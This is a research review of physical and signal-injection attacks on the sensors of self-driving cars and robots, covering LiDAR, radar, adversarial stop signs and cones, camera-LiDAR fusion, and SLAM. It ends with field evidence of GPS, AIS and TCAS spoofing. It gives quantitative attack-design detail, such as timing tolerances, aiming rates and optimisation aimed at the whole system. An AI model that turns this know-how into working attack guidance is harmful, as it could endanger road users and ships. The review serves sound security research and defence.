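The attack hides objects by scattering their points to false depths. If the false echoes are spread evenly over 100 m, a point on a car 4 m long has about a 4% chance of staying at the car's depth. Of 200 points that would normally outline the car, about eight remain, surrounded by noise. Sato and colleagues report that the attack can remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 × 10 m, enough to cover five cars. The attacker doesn't need to know how the LiDAR scans.

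Fingerprinting should be harder to defeat because an echo also has to match the expected form. But a rapid stream of pulses contains many pairs, and some may have the right gap by chance.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) supports the finding. It describes high-frequency removal as one of the most effective LiDAR attacks and cites earlier research in which existing countermeasures couldn't prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. After the attack scrambles the point cloud, the remaining data contain almost no structure that software could use to recover the scene.

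For newer LiDARs, the evidence is stronger for attacks that hide an object than for attacks that create one. Hiding attacks are also easier to detect, because they produce thousands of randomly placed points, whereas a phantom car looks like ordinary traffic. A car that recognises the interference could at least slow down.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks that inject signals other than laser light, such as radio waves, into a LiDAR's electronics. Checking the timing of light pulses may offer little protection if the false signal enters after the light detector.

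### Moving patterns that mislead a LiDAR about its own position

Some machines use LiDAR to find their own position as well as to detect objects. In a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), the software builds a map as the machine moves and finds the shift that best aligns each new scan with the earlier ones. In places with many walls, posts and parked cars, the real points greatly outnumber an attacker's false ones, which makes the position estimate hard to change.

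A simplified example shows how a small share of false points can still cause a large error. Suppose the software averages the shifts that all the points indicate. If 19,000 real points indicate the correct position and 1,000 false ones indicate a position 20 cm away, the estimate is wrong by 1 cm. If the attacker moves the false pattern before every scan, and the LiDAR completes ten scans a second, the error can grow by 10 cm a second, or 6 m in a minute. This assumes that the software bases each estimate on the last one and that no other sensor corrects the error. Real software also discards points that differ too much from the rest, so the attacker can't just use a larger shift.

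Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, designed moving patterns based on how the software aligns scans. They report that older laser attacks on SLAM often fail in cities and indoors, where the moving patterns succeed significantly more often. The older attacks therefore failed partly because their patterns were poorly chosen, much as in Cao and colleagues' first attempts to create an obstacle.

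### Imitating a radar echo

Automotive radar can also pick up signals that an attacker transmits. Khan and colleagues list attacks that could cause a car to misjudge obstacles, including radio signals that alter raw radar data. The simplest way to produce a false echo is to receive the radar's chirp and send it back after a delay. The delay makes the false object appear farther away than the attacker's equipment. To make it appear closer, the attacker has to predict the next chirp and transmit early.

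The false echo also needs a plausible speed. Many automotive radars operate near 77 gigahertz, where an object approaching at 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5 kilohertz. An attacker who generates the chirp with separate equipment has to match the radar's frequency extremely closely, because a mismatch of just one part in a million is 77 kilohertz. With a chirp that climbs 10 megahertz every microsecond, this mismatch changes the measured distance by only 1.2 metres but adds 150 metres per second to the measured speed. Most car radars can't measure such a high speed and would report a lower, essentially arbitrary value.

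Tracking software could detect a false object if its distance doesn't change as its speed implies. Relaying the radar's original chirp avoids most of this mismatch because the copy keeps the radar's frequency. Reports of radar experiments should therefore include a false object's speed and how long it lasts, because its distance alone would overstate how convincing it is.

### How the experiments compare

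The table covers the main experiments on cameras and LiDARs. The results measure different things, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Experiment | Signal and target | Distance or setting | What the attacker needs to know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues, 2020 | Projected light, camera | 1 to 5 m | Camera and classifier | Chosen label in up to 100% of attempts indoors; outdoors at 4 m, 51% at dusk and 0% at noon |
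| Ji and colleagues, 2021 | Ultrasound, image stabiliser | Short range | Camera model; detector's labels and scores | Detectors failed nearly 100% of the time, according to Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues |
| Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues, 2026 | Low-pitched sound, webcam | Webcam fixed to the speaker | Frequencies that shake the camera | Detection rate nearly 10% lower |
| *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026 | Radio waves, camera cable | 5 cm | Frequencies that the cable picks up | Visible changes in the picture |
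| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Laser, 16-beam LiDAR | Indoors, then added to road recordings | LiDAR's timing and the full model | False obstacle in about 75% of attempts |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | Laser, LiDAR | Moving vehicles | LiDAR's timing | At least 90% of an obstacle's points removed in 92.7% of attempts |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | Laser, nine LiDARs | Removal across an area of 10 × 10 m | Timing to create objects, nothing to remove them | Chosen patterns feasible on one model only; removal without synchronisation also affects newer models |
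| Nagata and colleagues, 2026 | Laser, LiDAR used for positioning | Cities and indoor spaces | How the software aligns scans | Larger position errors than older attacks could reliably cause |

Aiming is harder on the road than on a stationary bench, where the attacker can aim once. A laser that is 0.1 degrees off target misses by 1.7 cm at 10 m and by 17 cm at 100 m, which may be enough to miss the LiDAR's receiver. To follow a car passing 3 m away at 50 km/h, the attacker would have to turn the laser at about 265 degrees a second at the closest point. Cao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that only road tests could show whether their attack was practical, and suggested a wider beam to make aiming easier. A wider beam spreads the same power over a larger area, so less of it reaches the sensor.

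The attack also has little time to work. If a projector has a range of 5 m and stands 3 m to the side of the car's path, the car is within range for 8 m. At 50 km/h that takes 0.58 seconds, or about 17 frames at 30 frames a second. The ghost has to cover the sign in those frames while the sign moves and grows in the picture, and Man and colleagues say the overlap must be nearly complete. They argue that a few altered frames can be enough to cause a wrong action.

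Whether that is true depends on the software that comes after the perception model. Apollo, for instance, combines detections from consecutive frames before it reports a tracked obstacle. An attack that succeeds in half of all frames could produce a steady false object if the successes are consecutive, or have no effect if they are scattered. Most bench tests report success per image or attempt, which doesn't show whether the successes were consecutive.

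## Tests of whole systems, in simulation and on the road

A car can miss a stop sign in half of its camera frames and still stop in time, because its software combines many frames before it acts. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the perception model's output or an earlier stage. A few teams have tested attacks on systems that also include the software that tracks objects, plans a path and brakes. The share of runs in which the car crashed or broke a traffic rule ranged from 0 to 100% across these tests, and the attack's success rate against the perception model predicted that share poorly.

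### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed patterns that make a camera's object detector miss a stop sign. They chose the most effective published attack for each of several detectors, printed the signs at full size and filmed them beside a real road from 45 m down to 4 m. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

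They then used these rates in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied correct detections of the sign, and they added software that randomly discarded these detections as often as the detector had missed the real sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo, and software that controlled the brakes and steering. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

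The car never crossed the stop line. Against the detectors alone, the five attacks succeeded on average 71%, 53%, 53%, 41% and 5% of the time. The 5% figure may understate the last attack's strength, because Wang and colleagues used a pattern supplied by the attack's designers on a differently trained version of the detector.

The 71% is also misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2, the detector in question, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. The attack therefore scored about 100% in five of the nine ranges whether or not the alterations had any effect. The same calculation for an unaltered sign gives 66%. Between 10 and 15 m, where detection matters for a car travelling at 25 mph, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

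Ten runs is also a small sample. If the true violation rate at one speed were 26%, ten runs would still include no violations about one time in 20. But there were no violations under any of the five attacks, so it is unlikely that any of them was reliably dangerous under these conditions.

### Why a few detections are enough

A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames. It typically starts a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it only after R consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign with probability m in each frame, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in R given frames in a row is

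mᴿ

Apollo uses R = 6. If an attack succeeds in 60% of frames, the chance that it succeeds in six frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

The misses also have to come early enough. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 m. Once the car is closer than that, hiding the sign achieves nothing more, since it can no longer stop at the line anyway. Just before that point, between 15 and 20 m, one of the attacks on the detector YOLOv3 still left the sign visible in 90.4% of frames. The chance of six misses in a row was less than one in a million.

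The simulation probably produces too few of these runs of misses because it discards each detection independently. On a real road, a sign that fools the detector in one frame looks almost the same in the next. In the extreme case, an attack with a 60% success rate would hide the sign throughout 60% of approaches.

Software can also keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign then has to prevent the software from ever starting to track it, because missing the sign in later frames has no effect. The same memory would help an attacker who creates a false sign, since fooling the software for a few frames could keep the sign in memory until the car had passed its apparent location.

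The result depends on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated one attack at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance from 20 m to 36 m. The car now had to recognise the sign at a distance where the attack worked well. It crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. With hard braking, both rates were zero. Some of these failures might have happened without an attack, because the detector found an unaltered sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m.

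### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned to improve the attacks. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

s = f × L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. For a car approaching at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², because the sign grows slowly while it is far away and quickly when it is near. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if every size were equally common.

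The redesigned attack weights the sizes correctly. It also concentrates on the distances at which hiding the sign can change the outcome, from where the sign first becomes detectable to where the car must start braking. The table shows the effect on three of the attacks, at the highest speed for which Wang and colleagues report a comparison.

| Detector | Average success against the detector, original | Redesigned | Runs that crossed the stop line, original | Redesigned |
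|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 53% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 41% | 62% | 0% | 100% |

Raising the success rate against the detector by about 20 percentage points was enough to go from never making the car run the sign to always doing so. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 has a lower average success rate against the detector than the original attack on YOLOv2, which never made the car run the sign. The redesigned attacks did worse at lower speeds because the car could brake later, when it was closer to the sign and the attacks were weaker. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLOv3 made the car cross the line in 40% of runs. The attack on YOLOv5 did so in 10%, and only after a further change to the pattern.

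Some older attacks also affect the whole system. When Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. Their redesigned pattern raised the collision rate to 82%. So the finding that existing attacks have no effect on the car applies to the stop signs and settings they tested, not to adversarial examples in general.

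### How attackers approach sensor fusion

The simulated car in these tests used only a camera to find the sign. Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, and how they combine them affects what an attacker has to achieve.

In late fusion, the attacker can either fool both sensors' models or make one produce a false result that the software will match with a genuine result from the other. In early fusion, the attacker has to find a combination of inputs that the single shared model misreads. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also describes a cascaded design. In one version, the camera model finds an object first, and the LiDAR model then searches only the part of the point cloud in that direction, including any false points the attacker has placed there.

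### An object that neither sensor detects

A tracker can bridge gaps between detections, but it cannot track an object that the perception models never detect. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to design such an object.

A sticker changes an object's colour, which has little effect on LiDAR, but changing an object's shape affects both LiDAR and cameras. The researchers simulated how a camera and a LiDAR would record a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone. They calculated how moving each point on its surface would change the perception models' output, and adjusted the shape in small steps. No point moved more than 2 cm along any axis, so the result looked like a slightly battered cone.

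The shape was hard to optimise because Apollo's LiDAR software sorts points into cells. A tiny change in shape usually leaves every point in the same cell, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. The researchers replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation while they designed the shape, then tested the finished object on the real software.

Researchers placed three kinds of object in 100 recorded road scenes and tried four pairings of LiDAR and camera models. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining the models' results could have recovered it. The success rate was 100% for a cone and a bench, and at least 91% for a child's toy car. Cones with random dents, similar in size to the changes made for the attack, escaped detection in only 8% of scenes, so the software could usually cope with ordinary damage.

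Small-scale physical tests gave similar results. The team 3D-printed the cone at about a seventh of its full size and placed it on a miniature road in front of a real camera and LiDAR. Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions but detected an ordinary cone at 19.

In the whole-system test, Apollo drove a simulated car along a single-lane road at 30 km/h. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Both models missed the altered cone in every logged frame, so tracking could not help. This is strong evidence that the attack works repeatedly in that scene, but weaker evidence about other roads, because the runs differed only slightly in timing and path.

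The attacker in this study knows both models completely. Objects designed for one pairing of models also fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time, but some pairings shared a model, so the figure probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar car. All the pairings used late fusion with fixed rules, and Cao and colleagues left early fusion for later work. They did not test the cone on a real self-driving car because of the cost and the danger.

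### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the LiDAR and assumed the attacker knew nothing about the perception software. They first repeated earlier attacks that place false points in empty space. Three of the four fusion programs they tested resisted these attacks, which generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is good evidence that fusion protects against a false object that appears in only one sensor's data.

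Their own method, the frustum attack, gets around this protection by using a real car that the camera can see. In a camera image, a car 1.8 m wide at 25 m looks as wide as an object 2.3 m wide at 32 m. The camera's detection is therefore consistent with anything inside a long pyramid, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. If the attacker places false LiDAR points inside that pyramid, in front of the real car or behind it, the fusion software may match them with the camera's image of the car.

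The attacker needs few points. In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 m behind it, and the fusion program reported a car at the false position and none at the true one. They don't know why the space behind an object is so vulnerable, but they suggest the models may have learned too narrowly from their training data.

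More than 75 million simulated attacks on recorded road scenes varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 m in front of the real car to 30 m behind it. Nearly every car between 15 and 60 m away was "attackable" with almost every program, which means only that at least one combination tested created a false detection. A real attacker has to choose a combination in advance and may choose badly, so the figure is an upper limit on success and shouldn't be compared with an ordinary attack success rate.

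### From a false detection to a wrong manoeuvre

One false detection is unlikely to affect a car that tracks objects over time. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore moved the false points gradually and fed the results to a Kalman-filter tracker. The tracker rejected any detection too far from its prediction, as a positioning filter rejects GPS outliers.

In one test, a real car stood on the far side of an intersection, 35 m away. Over two seconds, the researchers inserted ten clusters of false points, each closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted that a car would hit the victim in just over a second. A planner that relied on this prediction might brake or swerve sharply.

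In another test, the victim was following a car on a highway, and the tracker already had a high-confidence estimate of that car's position. Five false clusters over one second, each slightly farther away, caused the tracker to estimate that the car ahead was accelerating. Adaptive cruise control would probably speed up, even though the car ahead was holding a constant speed. The attack worked against an established track because no single step was large enough for the tracker to reject. A GPS spoofer can similarly shift a receiver's computed position little by little.

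The researchers also tried the attack on Apollo, which detected the false object and made an emergency stop. Because they could not alter the simulator's LiDAR data during a run, they recorded a normal drive, added the false points, ran Apollo on the altered recording and then replayed its commands in the simulator. This establishes that the false points can trigger the brakes. It can't show whether Apollo would have recovered as its own braking changed the view, because the test was not closed-loop.

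The physical evidence is more limited. A laser behind a parked car placed points in the right direction and moved them nearer and farther, but both the laser and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. The LiDAR was a VLP-16, the only model on which Sato and colleagues found it feasible to inject a chosen pattern. The frustum attack still exposes a serious weakness in fusion software, but newer LiDARs probably make it much harder to carry out.

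### Two false signals that agree

An attacker who deceives the camera as well as the LiDAR would not need a real car in the right place. In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues propose projecting infrared light into the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR. They assume the attacker works from 10 to 100 m away and can synchronise the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm in 50 milliseconds, so a longer delay would start to misalign the two false images.

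The danger of two matching false signals is plausible, but Khan and colleagues' simulation, which pasted pictures of pedestrians and clusters of points into recorded scenes, may not have tested it. In the one result they present, the PointPillars software detected a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They call PointPillars a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as using LiDAR only, and Khan and colleagues describe it the same way in their own background section. If they used the standard version, the points alone produced the pedestrian and the false picture made no difference.

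### Evidence from real vehicles

The tests that most completely trace an attack through to its outcome are mostly simulations. An exception is the 2020 demonstration in which altering a real speed-limit sign caused commercial Tesla cars to act wrongly. The apparent conflict with the stop-sign result can be explained by how a car uses each sign. A car has to remember a speed limit after passing the sign, so one confident misreading can affect its speed for a long stretch of road, whereas it has many chances to correct a misreading as it approaches a stop sign.

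Other experiments on vehicles measured sensor data or object detection, not driving decisions. The 2022 laser experiment on moving vehicles measured how many of an obstacle's LiDAR points disappeared. In the 2021 study of altered objects, Cao and colleagues mounted a LiDAR on a full-size car and manually drove it around a specially shaped 75 cm cube. Apollo's LiDAR model missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames and detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The test did not include a camera.

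Such gaps are typical of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers attribute the shortage of road tests to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Few research groups combine the necessary expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering.

### Whether researchers overstate the threat

The case for thinking the threat is overstated is that an attack has to work at the distance where the car makes its decision, persist long enough to affect the tracker, and often fool a second sensor. Papers that report only the share of misread frames do not measure any of this. The stop-sign tests are direct evidence that the omission matters, and the low success rates of isolated false points against sensor fusion support the same view. Many of the strongest results also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model or that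 the target is stationary.

The same experiments can also support the view that the threat is understated. When Wang and colleagues designed their attacks to account for the tracker and brakes, violations rose from zero to about 70% on average, so the original attacks may have failed because they were optimised for the wrong goal. Khan and colleagues make a related criticism of defences. Sixteen of the studies they reviewed propose some form of sensor fusion, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

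The two sides also tend to count failures differently, either per car or per altered object. For someone assessing a single car, an attack that works on 1% of approaches is a minor risk. But an altered sign or cone can stay in place all day, and if 1,000 vulnerable cars pass it before anyone removes it, a 1% success rate means about ten failures. A low success rate in a small simulation therefore can't rule out repeated failures on the road.

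Backup systems reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. Many cars have automatic emergency brakes that rely on radar or ultrasound, which might detect an object that the camera and LiDAR miss. Cao and colleagues cite tests in which such brakes failed to prevent 60% of crashes, and note that even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision. A test that counts only collisions with the hidden object would miss those rear-end collisions.

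On balance, the evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about the success rates reported in many papers, but not their doubts about the underlying weakness. The safeguards in the tracker and the fusion software stopped attacks whose designers had ignored them, but were much less effective when the designers had taken them into account.

### Robots controlled by a single model

The stop-sign result depends on a car having a separate tracker and planner. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the robot's movements directly. Feng and colleagues describe such models as replacing software built for particular tasks. A robot that uses one may have no list of tracked objects to check a single misleading image against.

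Small errors can matter more at close range, too. Suppose a robot's camera is 50 cm above a table and has a focal length of 600 pixels. If a false pattern makes the model misjudge a cup's position by 40 pixels, the hand misses the right place by 50 × 40 / 600, or 3.3 cm. A gripper that opens 8 cm around a cup 5 cm wide has 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so it would hit the cup.

Tests on single images would be a poor guide here too, because the robot's next pictures might reveal the mistake and let it correct its movement. But if the false signal moves with the camera or continues throughout the task, each correction could introduce a new error. A useful test would let the robot respond to what it sees. It would also distinguish between dropping a cup and striking a person, since both count as failures of the task.

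Safety checks designed for chatbots give little protection in this situation because they look for harmful language, and the instruction to move a cup is harmless. Feng and colleagues point out that text-based checks cannot verify that a movement is physically safe. They recommend checking each planned action against the limits of the machine and its surroundings, with hardware that can block unsafe commands. A limit on a robot arm's speed or force would still apply if a false image misled the model, as long as the limit did not depend on the same camera.

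## Observations of signal interference in the field

GPS spoofing is common outside the laboratory, especially near war zones. Most of it comes from armed forces trying to disrupt drones, missiles or shipping, but civil aircraft and ships pick up the same false signals. They then broadcast the wrong positions, so researchers can find spoofing by looking for movements that no real aircraft or ship could make.

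### Spoofed flights

The best-known figures for aviation come from OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, manufacturers and officials contributed. The report estimates that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Between 15 July and 15 August, spoofing affected 41,000 flights, about 1,280 a day. The worst-affected airspace was around Cyprus, where receivers often showed aircraft as being at Beirut airport.

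The workgroup also surveyed flight crew. Of almost 2,000 who replied, about 70% rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme. Crews who had experienced spoofing may have been more likely to reply, and the question measures concern rather than how often spoofing happens. The workgroup was most concerned about the system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. This system can give false alarms long after the spoofing ends, and pilots may learn to ignore it.

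OPSGROUP found no example of a targeted attack on a civil aircraft. With few exceptions, it attributes the spoofing to governments involved in regional conflicts.

The daily counts come from researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers use ADS-B broadcasts from OpenSky, a network of more than 7,000 receivers run largely by volunteers and institutions. Their software looks for sudden jumps, unrealistic speeds and inconsistent altitudes, and keeps a false location only if several aircraft report it.

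Researchers found between 1,000 and 1,500 affected flights a day from about May 2024, then fewer than 500 from around September. The number fell mainly because there was less spoofing in the Middle East and the Black Sea. One spoofer in the Middle East ran almost all day during the summer but only intermittently afterwards. A few transmitters near busy routes can therefore account for much of the worldwide total. These figures agree with OPSGROUP's, but this is not independent confirmation because both come from the same team and network.

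The method also can't detect an attack on a single aircraft. Felux and colleagues acknowledge that a capable military attacker could slowly steer one aircraft off course without affecting others. OPSGROUP also had crew reports, but those would include only attacks the crew noticed. OPSGROUP's finding is good evidence that most spoofing isn't aimed at civil aircraft, but much weaker evidence that nobody has ever targeted one. The network has gaps over oceans, much of Africa and closed airspace such as Ukraine's.

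FrontierSI used a check from Aireon, a data supplier that receives ADS-B broadcasts by satellite. When several satellites pick up the same message, Aireon can calculate where it came from using the differences in arrival time and frequency. It flags the aircraft if the reported position is more than about three nautical miles (5.6 km) from the calculated one. The check doesn't depend on odd movements, and it can expose a false position on a single aircraft even when the aircraft's own equipment reports that its GPS is working well.

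FrontierSI describes three cases outside the usual conflict zones. In July 2025, an aircraft over Myanmar appeared to be in Australian-controlled airspace, more than 3,000 miles away, for about four minutes. Near Townsville, Australia, an aircraft's reported position jumped twice, for 15 and 30 seconds. In Lima, Peru, an aircraft on its final approach appeared lined up with a parallel runway. Parallel runways are usually much less than 5.6 km apart, so the sideways shift alone probably wouldn't have triggered the check. FrontierSI doesn't explain what did.

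These cases show that spoofing can affect flights far from the best-known hotspots, but not how often it does. FrontierSI's worldwide numbers are OPSGROUP's figures from summer 2024, which are a poor guide to how many flights spoofing affects in 2026. Aireon also sells the monitoring data, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Spoofed ships

Ships broadcast their identity and GPS position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the maritime counterpart of ADS-B. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

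The analysis first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted the ship's next position, assuming constant speed and course. A position report counted as suspicious if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode began when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were suspicious.

They then looked for ships with matching errors. For each episode, they drew a line from the ship's last normal position before it to the first normal position after it. Where lines from different ships crossed close together, they marked a possible spoofing zone. This step excludes ships with faulty equipment and ships that falsify their own reports, because these problems usually affect one vessel at a time.

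The analysis found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less, but 213 vessels had at least 20 episodes each. Raymaker and colleagues identified 31 zones and graded the evidence for each:

| Grade | Zones | Where | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asia | Distinctive false tracks and outside reports of spoofing |
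| Newly identified | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive false tracks only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic | Shared errors with a less distinctive pattern |

The locations of the zones are more reliable than the count of affected ships. All 31 zones remained when Raymaker and colleagues varied the 5 km threshold from 2 to 10 km. The method typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships in 22 of the world's busiest ports, where no spoofing had been reported. But the count for the Gulf of Mexico rises from 13 ships under the strict rule to 1,196 if one suspicious report is enough to include a ship.

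The Gulf of Mexico event lasted one day, 31 December. Almost 200 ships appeared to jump at the same time, either straight north, south, east or west. AIS messages store latitude and longitude separately, so corrupted data could produce a similar pattern. Public data from a US government agency show the same event, which makes a fault in one supplier's processing unlikely. Raymaker and colleagues suggest military testing or operations as a possible cause, but no outside report confirms spoofing there.

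Five of the nine newly identified zones are in the Baltic and North Sea. Felux and colleagues found more than 3,000 flights with false positions in Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast, during roughly the same period. That makes spoofing of ships in the region more plausible, but a transmitter that reaches aircraft may not reach ships. The Earth's curvature limits its range to roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

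where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A transmitter at 100 m can reach a ship's antenna at 30 m from about 64 km away, and an airliner at 11,000 m from about 470 km. Felux and colleagues estimated the Kaliningrad transmitter's position by fitting a circle to the last correct positions of aircraft at similar heights. The circle's radius was 220 km, well within range of an airliner but much too far for most ships.

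In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after spoofing shifted its reported position onto a false straight line. It was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' reported positions had been shifted onto lines at the same latitude in January. The latitudes match to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre, so the same source was probably active months before the accident.

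Raymaker and colleagues call their count a lower limit because the method misses errors below 5 km, short episodes and attacks on single ships. That holds only if the zones they found are real, which is uncertain for the nine suggestive ones. AIS also records only the position that a receiver calculated, so it can't identify the transmitter causing the interference or its operator.

### False collision warnings near Washington

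On 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings about another aircraft that none of the pilots could see. The warnings continued on and off for three hours and came from the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the timing of the replies. The replies carry no authentication, and pilots must immediately follow a TCAS command to climb or descend, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise.

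*Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues presented in February 2026, reconstructs the events from air traffic recordings and 110 TCAS messages that the aircraft broadcast. Eight aircraft received commands to manoeuvre, two received only advisory warnings, and three broke off their approach.

An equipment fault is unlikely, because aircraft built by two manufacturers between 2004 and 2021 behaved the same way. A real intruder also fits the evidence poorly. Its median reported distance was 370 m, in good visibility, yet no pilot saw it and controllers had no matching radar return. Its reported altitude was 2,300 feet in 106 of the 110 messages, which suggests a fixed setting.

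The reported distances, if accurate, are also inconsistent with a stationary aircraft, because circles with those radii drawn around each victim don't meet at one point. Longo and colleagues argue that a transmitter on the ground was replying too early, which made the false aircraft appear closer than the transmitter. They used early replies in a shielded enclosure to make a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer. This test supports their explanation but can't establish what happened in Washington.

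They then estimated the transmitter's location by testing many possible positions against the reported directions and distances. The best estimate was about 890 m from the centre of P-56B, an area of restricted airspace. They also gave P-56B a likelihood of 94.1%, which is the chance that the transmitter was there divided by the chance that it was in a circle of the same size around the most likely location. If that circle had a 20% chance of containing the transmitter, P-56B would have an 18.8% chance.

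The claim that data from two aircraft narrowed the search to 4.3 square km needs similar caution. That area is a 33% confidence region, so by the method's estimate, the transmitter was more likely to be outside it. The calculation also assumes a single, stationary transmitter.

Longo and colleagues use the case to challenge an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that described attacks on TCAS as unlikely outside a laboratory. But according to a letter from members of a congressional committee, the FAA traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the US Secret Service had deployed near the approach path. The FAA had not published an official explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper.

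The two accounts largely agree on the physical cause, a transmitter on the ground near protected airspace, but differ on whether to call the incident an attack. Longo and colleagues suggest that a foreign state may have chosen the location to cast suspicion on the US government, but they offer no evidence. The incident is strong evidence that false collision warnings can occur outside a laboratory. If the Secret Service's equipment was responsible, it is much weaker evidence about how likely an outsider is to carry out such an attack.

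No learned model was involved. TCAS follows fixed rules, and the pilots carried out its commands.

### Wrong labels without an attack on the model

Untargeted spoofing can still harm an AI system that treats position reports as true. Besides sending SkyScan's camera towards empty sky, it could mislead software that learns normal shipping routes from AIS. Spoofing made a cruise ship off Sochi, on the Black Sea, appear to sail in circles. If enough such tracks entered the training data, a model might treat circling there as normal and fail to flag a ship that was faking its movements.

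The overall share of bad data can understate the problem. Only 0.7% of vessels in the shipping study had an episode, but between 902 and 2,297 of the affected vessels were in the Black Sea, depending on how strictly Raymaker and colleagues counted. Training data drawn mainly from that region would therefore contain a much higher share of false tracks than worldwide data.

Large errors are fairly easy to remove with the tests that researchers use to detect spoofing, but small ones can still do harm. For example, software might use AIS to label ships in satellite images. At 10 m per pixel, a 200 m ship is 20 pixels long, and a position error of 500 m moves its label by 50 pixels, onto empty water or a neighbouring ship. That error is only a tenth of the 5 km threshold in the shipping study.

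Excluding data from known spoofing zones wouldn't remove all the affected data. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, and about 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace. Removing every suspicious flight or ship could also leave a dataset with too few examples from the Black Sea and eastern Mediterranean.

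Some ships falsify their positions deliberately. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions, mainly oil tankers, that probably did this. One of them, the *Hyperion*, reported false positions on land near Vladivostok while nearby ships reported normally. People in port could see the ship, so the false reports were probably meant for distant regulators and companies that track oil shipments. Turning AIS off instead would have attracted suspicion. If those observers use learned models, the tankers are feeding the models false data, but the paper doesn't identify any model that was deceived.

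### Attacks on deployed perception models

None of these studies documents an attacker deceiving a perception model through a camera, LiDAR or other sensor in everyday use. They examine position reports and collision warnings, so they weren't designed to find such a case. The altered speed-limit sign that made Tesla cars accelerate was a demonstration by researchers.

The closest real-world parallel is GPS spoofing against drones. According to OPSGROUP, military units use it to disrupt hostile drones, and police use it to force drones to land near public events. Both uses deliberately attack a machine through its sensors, but they target its position estimate, not a model that recognises objects.

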